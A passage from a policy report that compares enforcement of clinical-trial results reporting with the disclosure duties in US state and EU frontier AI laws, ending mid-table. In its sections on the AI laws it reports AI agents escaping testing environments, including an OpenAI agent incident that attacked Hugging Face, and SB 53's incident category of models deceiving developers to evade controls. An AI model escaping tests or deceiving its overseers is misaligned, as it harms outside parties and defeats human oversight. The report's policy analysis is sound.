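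The *BMJ* published the reminder trial in September 2014. The researchers took 379 trials that had posted no results more than a year after their primary completion dates. They emailed the parties responsible for 190 of these, chosen at random, and sent no email about the other 189. All were phase 4 trials with at least one US site, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Results Reporting Improved with Email Reminders* (2014). The researchers presented the email as a survey, in which they noted the delay and asked why no results had appeared, but its real purpose was to remind recipients of the law.

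After three months, 19% of the trials in the email group had posted results, compared with 13% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.096). After six months, the shares were 24% and 14% (p = 0.014). The emails therefore produced about one extra set of results for every ten sent, but about three quarters of the trials in the email group still had no results posted.

The researchers also repeated the analysis without 48 of the trials. Their figures imply that all 48 had posted results within three months, probably because the sponsors had submitted them before the emails went out. Among the remaining trials, 12% of the email group and 3% of the comparison group had posted results within six months. The gain is still about nine percentage points, but hardly any of these trials reported without a reminder.

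The researchers assigned the emails at random, so the emails probably caused the difference. It's less clear which part of the email worked. Some recipients may have learned about the duty for the first time, and others may have disliked being asked for an excuse.

Reminders also seem to help with an easier task, finishing a trial's registration. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* cites a 2023 study at the German trial registry, which emailed researchers who had started but not finished registering a trial. Five weeks later, 11% of those trials had completed registrations, compared with 4% of trials whose teams received no email.

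If the FDA's messages of March 2026 worked as well as the emails in the *BMJ* trial, they would produce about 300 extra sets of results from the roughly 3,000 trials they covered. The number could be higher, because sponsors fear a regulator more than a team of academics. It could be lower, because the FDA wrote about all kinds of trials and some of their sponsors may no longer exist.

Outsiders would struggle to send such reminders on a large scale. Doctors who wrote to the *BMJ* about the trial pointed out that the registry removes contact details from the public entry once a trial ends. The government can still reach the responsible parties, so it is much better placed to send reminders regularly.

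### Trials before and after the Act

Evidence on the law itself comes from *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability* (Marin dos Santos and Atallah, 2015), which examined 243 registered trials of five best-selling antibody drugs. It divided most of these trials into three groups by when they ended and whether the Act required their results to be reported.

| | Ended 2002–2006, before the Act | Ended 2008–2012, not covered | Ended 2008–2012, covered |
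|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 44 | 87 | 57 |
| Results on the registry | 14% | 36% | 70% |
| Journal article | 64% | 70% | 84% |
| Neither | 25% | 14% | 5% |

The Act probably doesn't account for the whole rise in reporting from 14% of the older trials to 70% of the covered ones, because the share also rose to 36% among trials that had no duty to report. The registry had no results database until September 2008, so sponsors of the older trials could only post results long after the trials had ended. Some companies may also have adopted a policy of posting results for every trial, in which case the Act could have indirectly raised reporting of the uncovered trials too.

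The gap between 36% and 70% is better evidence, because both groups of trials ended in the same years. However, the law covers only trials with a US link and excludes the earliest drug tests, and sponsors might have reported the covered trials more often even without it. The difference in journal articles between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

Five of the world's most profitable drugs are also a favorable sample, and the 70% includes late results. The 2012 audit by Prayle's team looked at all kinds of drugs and found much lower rates, but covered trials again had results about twice as often as uncovered ones. This makes it more likely that the Act had a real effect, although in both studies the covered and uncovered trials also differed in other ways.

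Journal articles may have become more reliable as well. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* describes a 2017 study of the trials behind heart and diabetes drugs that the FDA approved from 2005 to 2014. The researchers judged that 97% of the articles on trials from after the Act reported them transparently, compared with 84% of the articles on earlier trials. The study had no comparison group of trials from the same years that the Act didn't cover. Scandals over hidden results had also made editors and companies more careful, so the improvement may have had little to do with the Act.

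### The journal editors' rule

A private rule produced one of the clearest jumps in compliance, although it concerned registration, not results. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced the rule in September 2004. Teams with a trial already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register it, or the committee's journals would turn down their papers on it. A *New England Journal of Medicine* editorial, quoted in Open Access News (2006), compared this rule with the 1997 law through which Congress had tried to get trials of drugs for serious conditions onto ClinicalTrials.gov. According to UAEM, that law gave the government no significant means of enforcement.

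*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports the number of entries before and after the editors' deadline. It rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October.

Much of that surge came from teams registering trials that were already running, so the longer-term rate is a better measure of the rule's effect. The registry gained an average of about 48 trials a week from its opening in February 2000 until May 2005, and about 460 a week during the summer of 2005. By April 2007 it held more than 40,000 trials and was gaining more than 200 a week, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration*. That was less than half the summer 2005 rate but still about four times the earlier average.

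There were other pressures to register trials at the time. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Deborah Zarin of the National Library of Medicine said that the public outcry over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil (paroxetine) had made people understand why registries mattered. Maine also passed its registration law in 2005. But Zarin said that the "avalanche" began only after the editors' announcement, and the pattern of registrations supports her. The surge came just before the editors' deadline, and universities had the sharpest increase, as Ganguli noted in *A Question of Quality*. The scandals involved drug companies, and Maine's law applied to manufacturers, so neither explains very well why universities hurried. The editors' policy explains it better, because university researchers need to publish.

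Companies responded to the deadline by registering their trials, but some put as little as they could in the entries. Of the 2,670 studies that companies registered between the two counts, 24% left the primary outcome field blank, and many of the others were vague. HealthDay reported that by October 2005 Novartis had completed one of the fields only 3% of the time and Merck only 20%, while many competitors completed it every time. But the share of industry trials with a vague name for the treatment fell from 10% to 2%.

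### Warning letters

The FDA's letters have been followed by much higher reporting rates than the academics' emails. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) examined what happened after the 57 Pre-Notices about missing results that the FDA sent from 2013 to April 2021. By 17 August 2021, more than 90% of the recipients had reported their results. Their median time from letter to submission was about three weeks. According to UAEM, the FDA later gave Congress a similar figure for 92 Pre-Notices.

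There was no comparison group, and some recipients had eight years to respond, so the 90% alone is not very convincing. The three-week median is more useful because it implies that at least 45% of all recipients reported within about three weeks of the letter. In the comparison group of the reminder trial, only 14% posted results in six months. Even allowing for the time between submission and posting, it's hard to believe that so many sponsors would have reported in the same few weeks without a letter.

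The letters would probably be less effective if the FDA sent them for every overdue trial. The FDA had examined each case before writing, so few recipients could reply that the law didn't apply to them. Most recipients were companies, which report more reliably than universities, and none were federal agencies. A university whose investigator has left may have nobody who can prepare the results within three weeks.

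The letters may work less through fear than by correcting sponsors' mistakes or getting them to give reporting a higher priority. In correspondence that UAEM obtained, one sponsor said its results would take two months and asked whether this would count as "promptly". Another had filed for a delay after its deadline had passed. The filing was invalid, but the registry's software accepted it and displayed a later due date, so the sponsor could easily have thought it was on time until the FDA wrote in November 2020.

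The FDA didn't publish these early Pre-Notices at the time, so public embarrassment can't explain the response to them. It may explain part of the response to formal Notices. All three parties that had received a Notice by August 2021 submitted their results within a month, after failing to do so when they got the earlier letter. The Notice to Acceleron was public, and the NIH marked the company's registry entry "FDAAA 801 Violation". The company faced a possible fine and a public mark against it at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more.

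### Public exposure

Campaigners can publish the names of late sponsors without waiting for the FDA. In 2019 UAEM reported that 27 of 40 leading US research universities had broken the reporting law. Results were missing for 140 trials, or 31% of those it examined. UAEM contacted the universities and checked again in 2021. Columbia University's reporting rate had risen from 16.7% to 100%, and Northwestern University's from 30% to 100%.

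UAEM describes this as a tremendous increase. But the two universities had started near the bottom, and the most striking cases in a group of 40 will usually look better than the group as a whole. Ramachandran and colleagues wrote in December 2021 that only 17 of the top 40 universities complied fully. UAEM's 2019 figures imply that 13 did so then. If the two lists contain roughly the same universities, the number with a perfect record rose by only four. (That's a harsh test, since one missing result spoils a perfect record, and many more trials had become due by 2021.)

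Several other things changed over those two years. Seife and Lurie had sued the government in December 2018, the FDA resumed sending Pre-Notices in 2020, and universities were hiring staff to handle registry entries. Older trials also had two more years to report late. The campaign may well have persuaded Columbia to act, but nobody has compared the universities that UAEM contacted with similar ones that it did not.

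A newer campaign had a much smaller result. UAEM used TrialsTracker data to press 39 sponsors with poor reporting records. According to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026), the sponsors' compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and some sponsors made no progress or got worse.

An increase that small could have happened without a campaign. In the reminder trial, 13% of the trials in the comparison group posted results within three months although nobody had emailed their sponsors. At that rate, a sponsor that had reported 80 of its 100 due trials would post two or three of the 20 missing results, and its compliance would rise by 2.6 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the campaign failed, because new trials coming due could lower compliance, and three months is a short time for a university to change its procedures. The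 FDA's mass messages probably had little to do with the increase, because the agency didn't send them until 30 March.

### Europe's rule and the pressure on universities

The European Union also expects sponsors to post results on its own register within a year of a trial's completion. For years, sponsors faced little threat of punishment for breaking this rule. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (2018) found that sponsors had posted results for about half of the trials whose results were due.

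That is worse than the 63.8% that the same Oxford group found for the United States in 2019, when sponsors there could face large daily fines. But the FDA had never imposed one, and the two rules cover different trials, so we can infer little from the gap about the effect of fines. We could measure that effect only after a country had collected some.

In some places the European record then improved without fines. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* partly credits the EU Trials Tracker, a public website that showed which sponsors were late. An advocacy campaign accompanied the site, and policymakers eventually demanded change from research institutions, which quickly improved their reporting. In Britain, a parliamentary committee pressured universities, although UK sponsors had no legal duty to make their results public.

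The website, the campaign and the politicians all put pressure on universities at about the same time, so we can't separate their effects. Published rates probably helped the politicians, because they could ask a university about its own rate. But the improvement doesn't seem to have extended to every register. In October 2020, thirty UK universities still had well over a thousand finished trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov. US law required very few of those results, and a university that wants to satisfy its critics will naturally start with the register they are watching.

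The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014 made sponsors liable to fines for missing the one-year deadline for reporting results, but in practice fines are rare, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). Of the public-sector trials that finished in France in 2021, only 21% had results on a registry within three years, compared with 69% of private-sector trials. These figures are a poor test of the fines because the Regulation only began to apply in January 2022, but they do show that public institutions in France were well behind companies, as in the United States.

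A report from the French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2025) recommended taking the posting of results into account when funding trials and assessing researchers, and building a free tool to generate the results template. Prescrire says that the Paris public hospitals responded with a plan to post results by 2028 for all the trials they fund. This fits the view that public institutions fail to report mostly because of inertia, but it is too early to tell whether the plan will work.

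### Studies that the FDA ordered

When the FDA approves a drug, it can require the company to run further studies, or the company can agree to run them. Unlike with an ordinary trial, a regulator is waiting for the results. In July 2026, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reported on an analysis of 88 of these trials. Of the 76 that companies had completed, 67 (88%) had public results, and 58 (76%) had results on ClinicalTrials.gov.

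An earlier study of trials that companies had agreed to run found an even higher share, with results on the registry for 22 of the 23 registered trials that had ended. By comparison, companies had posted results for 68% of 300 finished trials of drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for further clinical studies. Both groups were company trials of drugs already on sale, so the usual difference between companies and universities can't explain the gap.

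The FDA's attention is a plausible explanation. A company can't easily forget a study it has to keep discussing with the regulator, and it has no reason to withhold the results from the public registry if the FDA will see them anyway. But the FDA asks for studies when it has an important question about a drug, and companies may take more trouble over those than over a small trial of a possible new use. The higher of the two rates also comes from only 23 trials. The gap between 76% and 68% is modest and could come from differences in how long ago the trials ended.

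Many of these studies run late even under FDA oversight. RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports the agency's figures for fiscal 2024, when 70% of the open studies it had required were on time, as were 80% of those companies had agreed to. Of the 316 studies the FDA had required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35%, and another 24% were delayed. The July 2026 analysis also found long delays, and companies were less likely to publish trials about safety, which patients arguably need most.

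A regulator that keeps asking for a particular study will probably see its results eventually, though perhaps late. Following up this way also takes a lot of resources. The FDA can follow a couple of thousand required studies, but the reporting law covers more than 20,000 trials.

### Conditions and deadlines

The editors' rule required a team to register its trial before it could get something it still wanted, publication in a good journal. The deadline for reporting results, by contrast, comes a year after the main data collection, when the researchers may already have published their article, spent the grant or lost interest in the drug.

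For universities, the likelihood of enforcement may have mattered more than the size of the penalty. They rushed to register their trials in the summer of 2005, when their researchers would otherwise have lost the chance to publish. When the law later required them to post results, they mostly missed the deadline. In the 2015 audit, after correcting for trials with no duty to report, at most about 6% of trials with academic or non-NIH government funding had results within a year. The law allowed fines of up to $10,000 a day, while journal editors could only reject a paper. But researchers could be fairly sure that the editors would check, and had almost no reason to expect a fine.

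However, registering a trial only requires a researcher to describe an existing plan, while entering results takes about 40 hours and the results may be embarrassing. The extra work must explain some of the difference between 2005 and the later record. Separating the two explanations would require testing a release condition for results, such as a journal refusing a team's next paper while results from its last trial are overdue, and no study has done this.

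After the 2022 audit, the NIH told senators that its computer system would block new awards until the grantee had resolved any overdue registrations or results, according to UAEM. In April 2023 it withheld approval of new research for two investigators with overdue trials. Researchers therefore face the requirement when they seek funding, and the NIH can enforce it without a hearing. Keyes and colleagues report that the NIH has also sent grantee institutions more than 300 letters about possible noncompliance. We don't yet know how many results the letters or the blocked awards produced.

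The FDA could impose a stronger condition on companies by refusing to approve their products until they report overdue results. But it told Congress in April 2023 that a failure to report results would not stop it from approving a drug. UAEM disagrees, and argues that the law requires companies to comply first. The law often lets a company postpone results from the trials that support its application until after approval, so the condition could sensibly apply only to the company's other overdue trials. Patients might then wait longer for a useful drug because of missing paperwork on an unrelated one, and the FDA may be right to think that better reporting wouldn't justify the delay.

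Release conditions also don't influence a party that wants nothing from the gatekeeper, such as a start-up that closed after its only drug failed. The journal editors partly avoided this problem by requiring registration before anyone enrolled, when a team couldn't yet know whether its results would be worth publishing. A team that skipped registration would give up its chance to publish a success. By the time results are due, a team whose trial failed knows that it failed, so it has less to lose by withholding them.

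Gatekeepers may also check that a document exists but not what it contains. The editors' rule got thousands of trials onto the registry, but about a quarter of the new industry entries had no primary outcome. Ten years later, Goldacre's team still found undeclared changes or omissions in most of the trials they checked in leading journals. The editors could have compared each article with the trial's registered outcomes before accepting it, but their rule didn't require it.

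## What the frontier AI laws require and who enforces them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish a safety report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The timing of this requirement resembles that of the journal editors' rule that a team must register its trial before it can publish. But no official has to see the report before release, so a developer can release the model without one and may face a fine later. The laws also set deadlines that start with events inside the company, which outsiders may never hear about.

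### California's two laws

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

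The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

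A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk or specify which tests to run. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach", in which developers explain whether and how they manage the risks.

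The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include all of this in a system card or model card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a model.

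Two other duties involve confidential reports. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

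Legislators removed several stronger provisions to meet opponents' concerns. According to the committee's analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to change, by regulation, which developers the law covers, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

California's other law, AB 2013, concerns training data and applies far more widely. It has no computing or revenue threshold and covers generative AI systems released to Californians since 1 January 2022, with a few exemptions, such as for some security and defense systems. The developer must post a high-level summary of the training data, including where the data came from and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The first summaries were due by 1 January 2026. Since then, developers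 have had to post one before each public release or substantial modification.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

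The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. (Some summaries still give thresholds from the original version. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, for example, put New York's casualty threshold at 100 people, but the replacement lowered it to 50.)

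New York gives developers much less time than California to report an incident. Developers in New York have 72 hours from when they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In California they have 15 days from "discovering" the incident, but the law doesn't define that term. Suppose a developer has good grounds on 3 March 2027 to believe that an incident has occurred, but its investigators don't confirm it until 20 March. The developer must report it in New York by 6 March. It could argue that it has until 4 April in California, although a court might decide that it had discovered the incident earlier.

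New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and requires a disclosure statement, which developers must renew every year. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to publish a safety framework starts a year later. The Act sets no later date for transparency reports, so that duty apparently begins in 2027.

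Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year and give it access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

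The audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties, although Levi and colleagues describe it as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duty to report incidents is in another section. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, since the framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, but the Act doesn't clearly require the auditor to check that every report was filed.

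### The European Union

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, a wider group than California's frontier models. Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to publish a summary of its training content, adopt a copyright policy, and keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty.

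The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. That threshold is a tenth of the American one. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

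### The duties side by side

The table lists the main reporting and documentation duties. A duty counts as a release condition if the developer must meet it before or when releasing or operating a model. The state penalties shown apply only to large developers.

| Duty | When due | Where it goes | Who can check | Maximum penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53:** safety framework | Since January 2026, with a yearly review | Public website | Anyone, for its existence | $1 million per violation | Continuing duty |
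| Change to the framework | 30 days after a material change | Public website | Anyone who kept the old version | $1 million | After-the-event deadline |
| Transparency report | At or before deployment | Public website | Anyone, for its existence | $1 million | Release condition |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | State office or other authority; state reports are confidential | Mostly insiders | $1 million | After-the-event deadline |
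| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another set schedule | State office, confidential | The office | $1 million | After-the-event deadline |
| **California AB 2013:** training-data summary | Before release | Public website | Anyone, for its existence | None in AB 2013 itself | Release condition |
| **New York and Illinois:** framework | From 2027 in New York, 2028 in Illinois | Public website | Anyone, for its existence | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Continuing duty |
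| Transparency report | At or before deployment, from 2027 | Public website | Anyone, for its existence | $1 million, then $3 million | Release condition |
| Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | State officials or other authority; state reports are confidential | Mostly insiders | $1 million, then $3 million | After-the-event deadline |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | State office, confidential | The office | $1 million, then $3 million | After-the-event deadline |
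| Disclosure statement | Before operating in the state, from 2027 | State office, which publishes a list of filers | Anyone, from the list | $1,000 a day | Release condition |
| **Illinois only:** audit report | Yearly from 2028, published 30 days after receipt | Public website and state officials, redacted | Anyone, for its existence | $1 million, then $3 million | After-the-event deadline |
| **EU AI Act:** training-content summary | When the model goes on the market | Public | Anyone, for its existence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Release condition |
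| Technical documentation | When the model goes on the market, then kept current | AI Office, on request | AI Office | Same | Release condition |
| Notice of systemic risk | Two weeks after meeting the threshold | Commission, which publishes a list of models | AI Office | Same | After-the-event deadline |
| Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | Mostly insiders | Same | After-the-event deadline |

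Outsiders can easily check most of the release conditions, because a public release is hard to miss and the document should be on the company's website. They would struggle to notice a missed deadline for reporting an incident, because they would first have to know that the incident had happened.

### When a duty arises

The computing threshold is difficult to check from outside. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing used in a model's initial training as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training. For a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens, this gives:

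6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations

That is just below the American threshold. But the state laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. If these took another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the laws would cover the model. When a developer doesn't publish these numbers, outsiders have to guess whether the laws cover its model.

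The guess matters more for companies near the threshold, and for small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, than for a company that already accepts that its flagship model is covered. SB 53 adds up the computing used for successive modifications of one model, but it isn't clear that the computing used to train a larger model counts toward the smaller model's total.

SB 53 partly addresses this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

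New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. This will make it easier to tell which companies are covered, because the lists will show who accepts that the law applies to them. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't show this for trials. A company missing from a list might be breaking the law or below the thresholds, and outsiders could check its revenue only if it publishes accounts.

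The phrase "substantially modified" gives the developer even more discretion. None of the three state frontier laws defines it, but they require a large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to write a loose test. It could also make a very different model through a series of small updates, none of which meets the test, without publishing a new report.

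AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This helps, but people could still disagree about what counts as material. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This test is clear, but outsiders still need computing figures to apply it.

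A company also does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it uses only internally, even if that model is its strongest and is in heavy use. The requirement applies when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. The company must send California a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a developer that made no assessment might argue that it had nothing to send. The developer's framework must still describe how it assesses and manages such risks, and state officials could ask why no summaries had arrived.

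The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the name suggests. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have occurred. These are a catastrophic risk that has caused harm, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) that injures or kills someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

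Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If such an incident hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, it seems the developer would have to report it only if the model had used that kind of deception. So a state office could receive very few reports even if every developer obeyed the law.

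Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can therefore usually tell when something has been redacted. But the transparency report only has to summarize the risk assessments, so a developer can often leave out an unfavorable detail without redacting anything.

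### Who can enforce the laws

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services receives the confidential reports, but the law doesn't let it fine anyone. In New York and Illinois, each state's attorney general also enforces the main penalties, and neither state lets private citizens sue for violations.

The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but these laws set no fine if it doesn't. Exempting smaller developers from fines seems a poor choice if they turn out to resemble small trial sponsors, who had the worst reporting record. But there may be few companies with so little revenue that can afford a frontier-scale training run.

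AB 2013 contains no penalty. The attorney general could probably sue under California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

New York has the strongest regulator of the three states. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and can write rules, including new reporting requirements. Large developers will share the office's costs, and Illinois will also charge them for its administrative costs. This funding could prevent some of the staffing problems that the FDA described, but it doesn't guarantee that the attorney general will have the staff to bring cases.

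Employees may be the most likely source of information about a hidden violation. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report violations or serious dangers to the attorney general, but legislators removed contractors from this protection. From January 2027, California must publish anonymized yearly totals of the incident and employee reports it has reviewed, so the public may learn how many incidents there were but probably not which companies had them.

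The European Commission has more direct powers. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It alone enforces the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so the Act's effect will depend heavily on how willing the Commission is to use these powers.

### Fines compared with revenue

A California fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, since a developer counts as large under the law only if its revenue exceeds $500 million. The percentage is far smaller for the biggest companies. The table uses 2025 revenue because SB 53 and the EU Act both use the previous year's revenue.

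| Company | Revenue | $1 million as a share | 3% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold for a large developer | $500 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| OpenAI (unaudited) | Over $20 billion, annualized | Under 0.005% | Over $600 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent (audited) | About $400 billion | 0.00025% | About $12 billion |

OpenAI's figure comes from its chief financial officer. It is a full-year projection based on the pace of sales late in 2025, so the company's actual 2025 revenue was lower. At $20 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The last column assumes that the Commission would count the revenue of the whole corporate group.

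Repeated violations would cost more. If a large developer released five models without transparency reports in 2028, and each release counted as one violation in each state, it could owe $5 million in California and $13 million each in New York and Illinois. The $31 million total is still only about 0.16% of $20 billion. The laws also don't specify whether a document that stays missing for a year counts as one violation or many, whereas the trial law sets a daily fine.

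The state fines are therefore too small to deter a large company that expects to gain much from withholding a document. They could still matter because a lawsuit brings bad publicity and may force the company to hand over internal records. The maximum European fine is large enough to matter by itself, but the Commission can impose a much smaller one.

### Federal pre-emption and California's proposals

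SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides, or pre-empts, it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, so the federal government would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a win in court to displace them.

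New York and Illinois went ahead despite the order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom still described California as filling a gap in federal rules. The state duties therefore appear intact, but a federal law or a court ruling could end them before there is much record of whether companies comply.

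Each state can also let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits, and New York requires a copy of each report the developer sends to federal authorities.

California may soon replace parts of its system. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency had prepared with outside experts. The recommendations would let the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's development. Licensed verifiers would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a developer could challenge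 the order in court.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the changes would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, require developers to report more kinds of incident, and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The state would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the state senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers they hope to work with again. Illinois's ban on financial interests wouldn't remove that pressure, because developers there will still choose their auditors.

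These recommendations have no legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). SB 53 lost its audit requirement and its larger fine in the legislature, so a law based on these recommendations could also be considerably weaker than what was proposed.

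Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same week, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its AI agents. The suit shows he is willing to take a leading developer to court, but it may not test SB 53, because he can also sue under many other laws.

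## What AI developers have published so far

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and the New York and Illinois laws do not apply until January 2027. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said it was too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and the EU's rules would affect companies' risk management. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the same month that it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Since then, a watchdog has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, a judge has declined to suspend AB 2013, and California has sued OpenAI over AI agents that escaped from its tests.

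### Late documents under voluntary promises

Before 2026, AI companies published model cards mostly because they had promised to or because it was customary. In 2023 Google and several other companies promised the White House they would publish reports on their significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025, but didn't publish a model card for it until about three weeks later. Critics complained that the card included little about tests for dangerous capabilities.

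Google had described the first release as experimental. A company might make a similar argument under SB 53, because the law doesn't count access given mainly for development or evaluation as deployment. The argument would probably fail for a model that ordinary customers could use.

### Release dates and document dates

An auditor could check whether developers meet the duty to publish a transparency report much as the TrialsTracker checks trials, by counting the days between a model's release and the publication of its safety document. The table gives this count for Gemini 2.5 Pro and for GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. For comparison, it also shows how long OpenAI took to inform the public about a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents (software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a site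 for sharing AI models.

| Event | Public document | Gap | Did the law require publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
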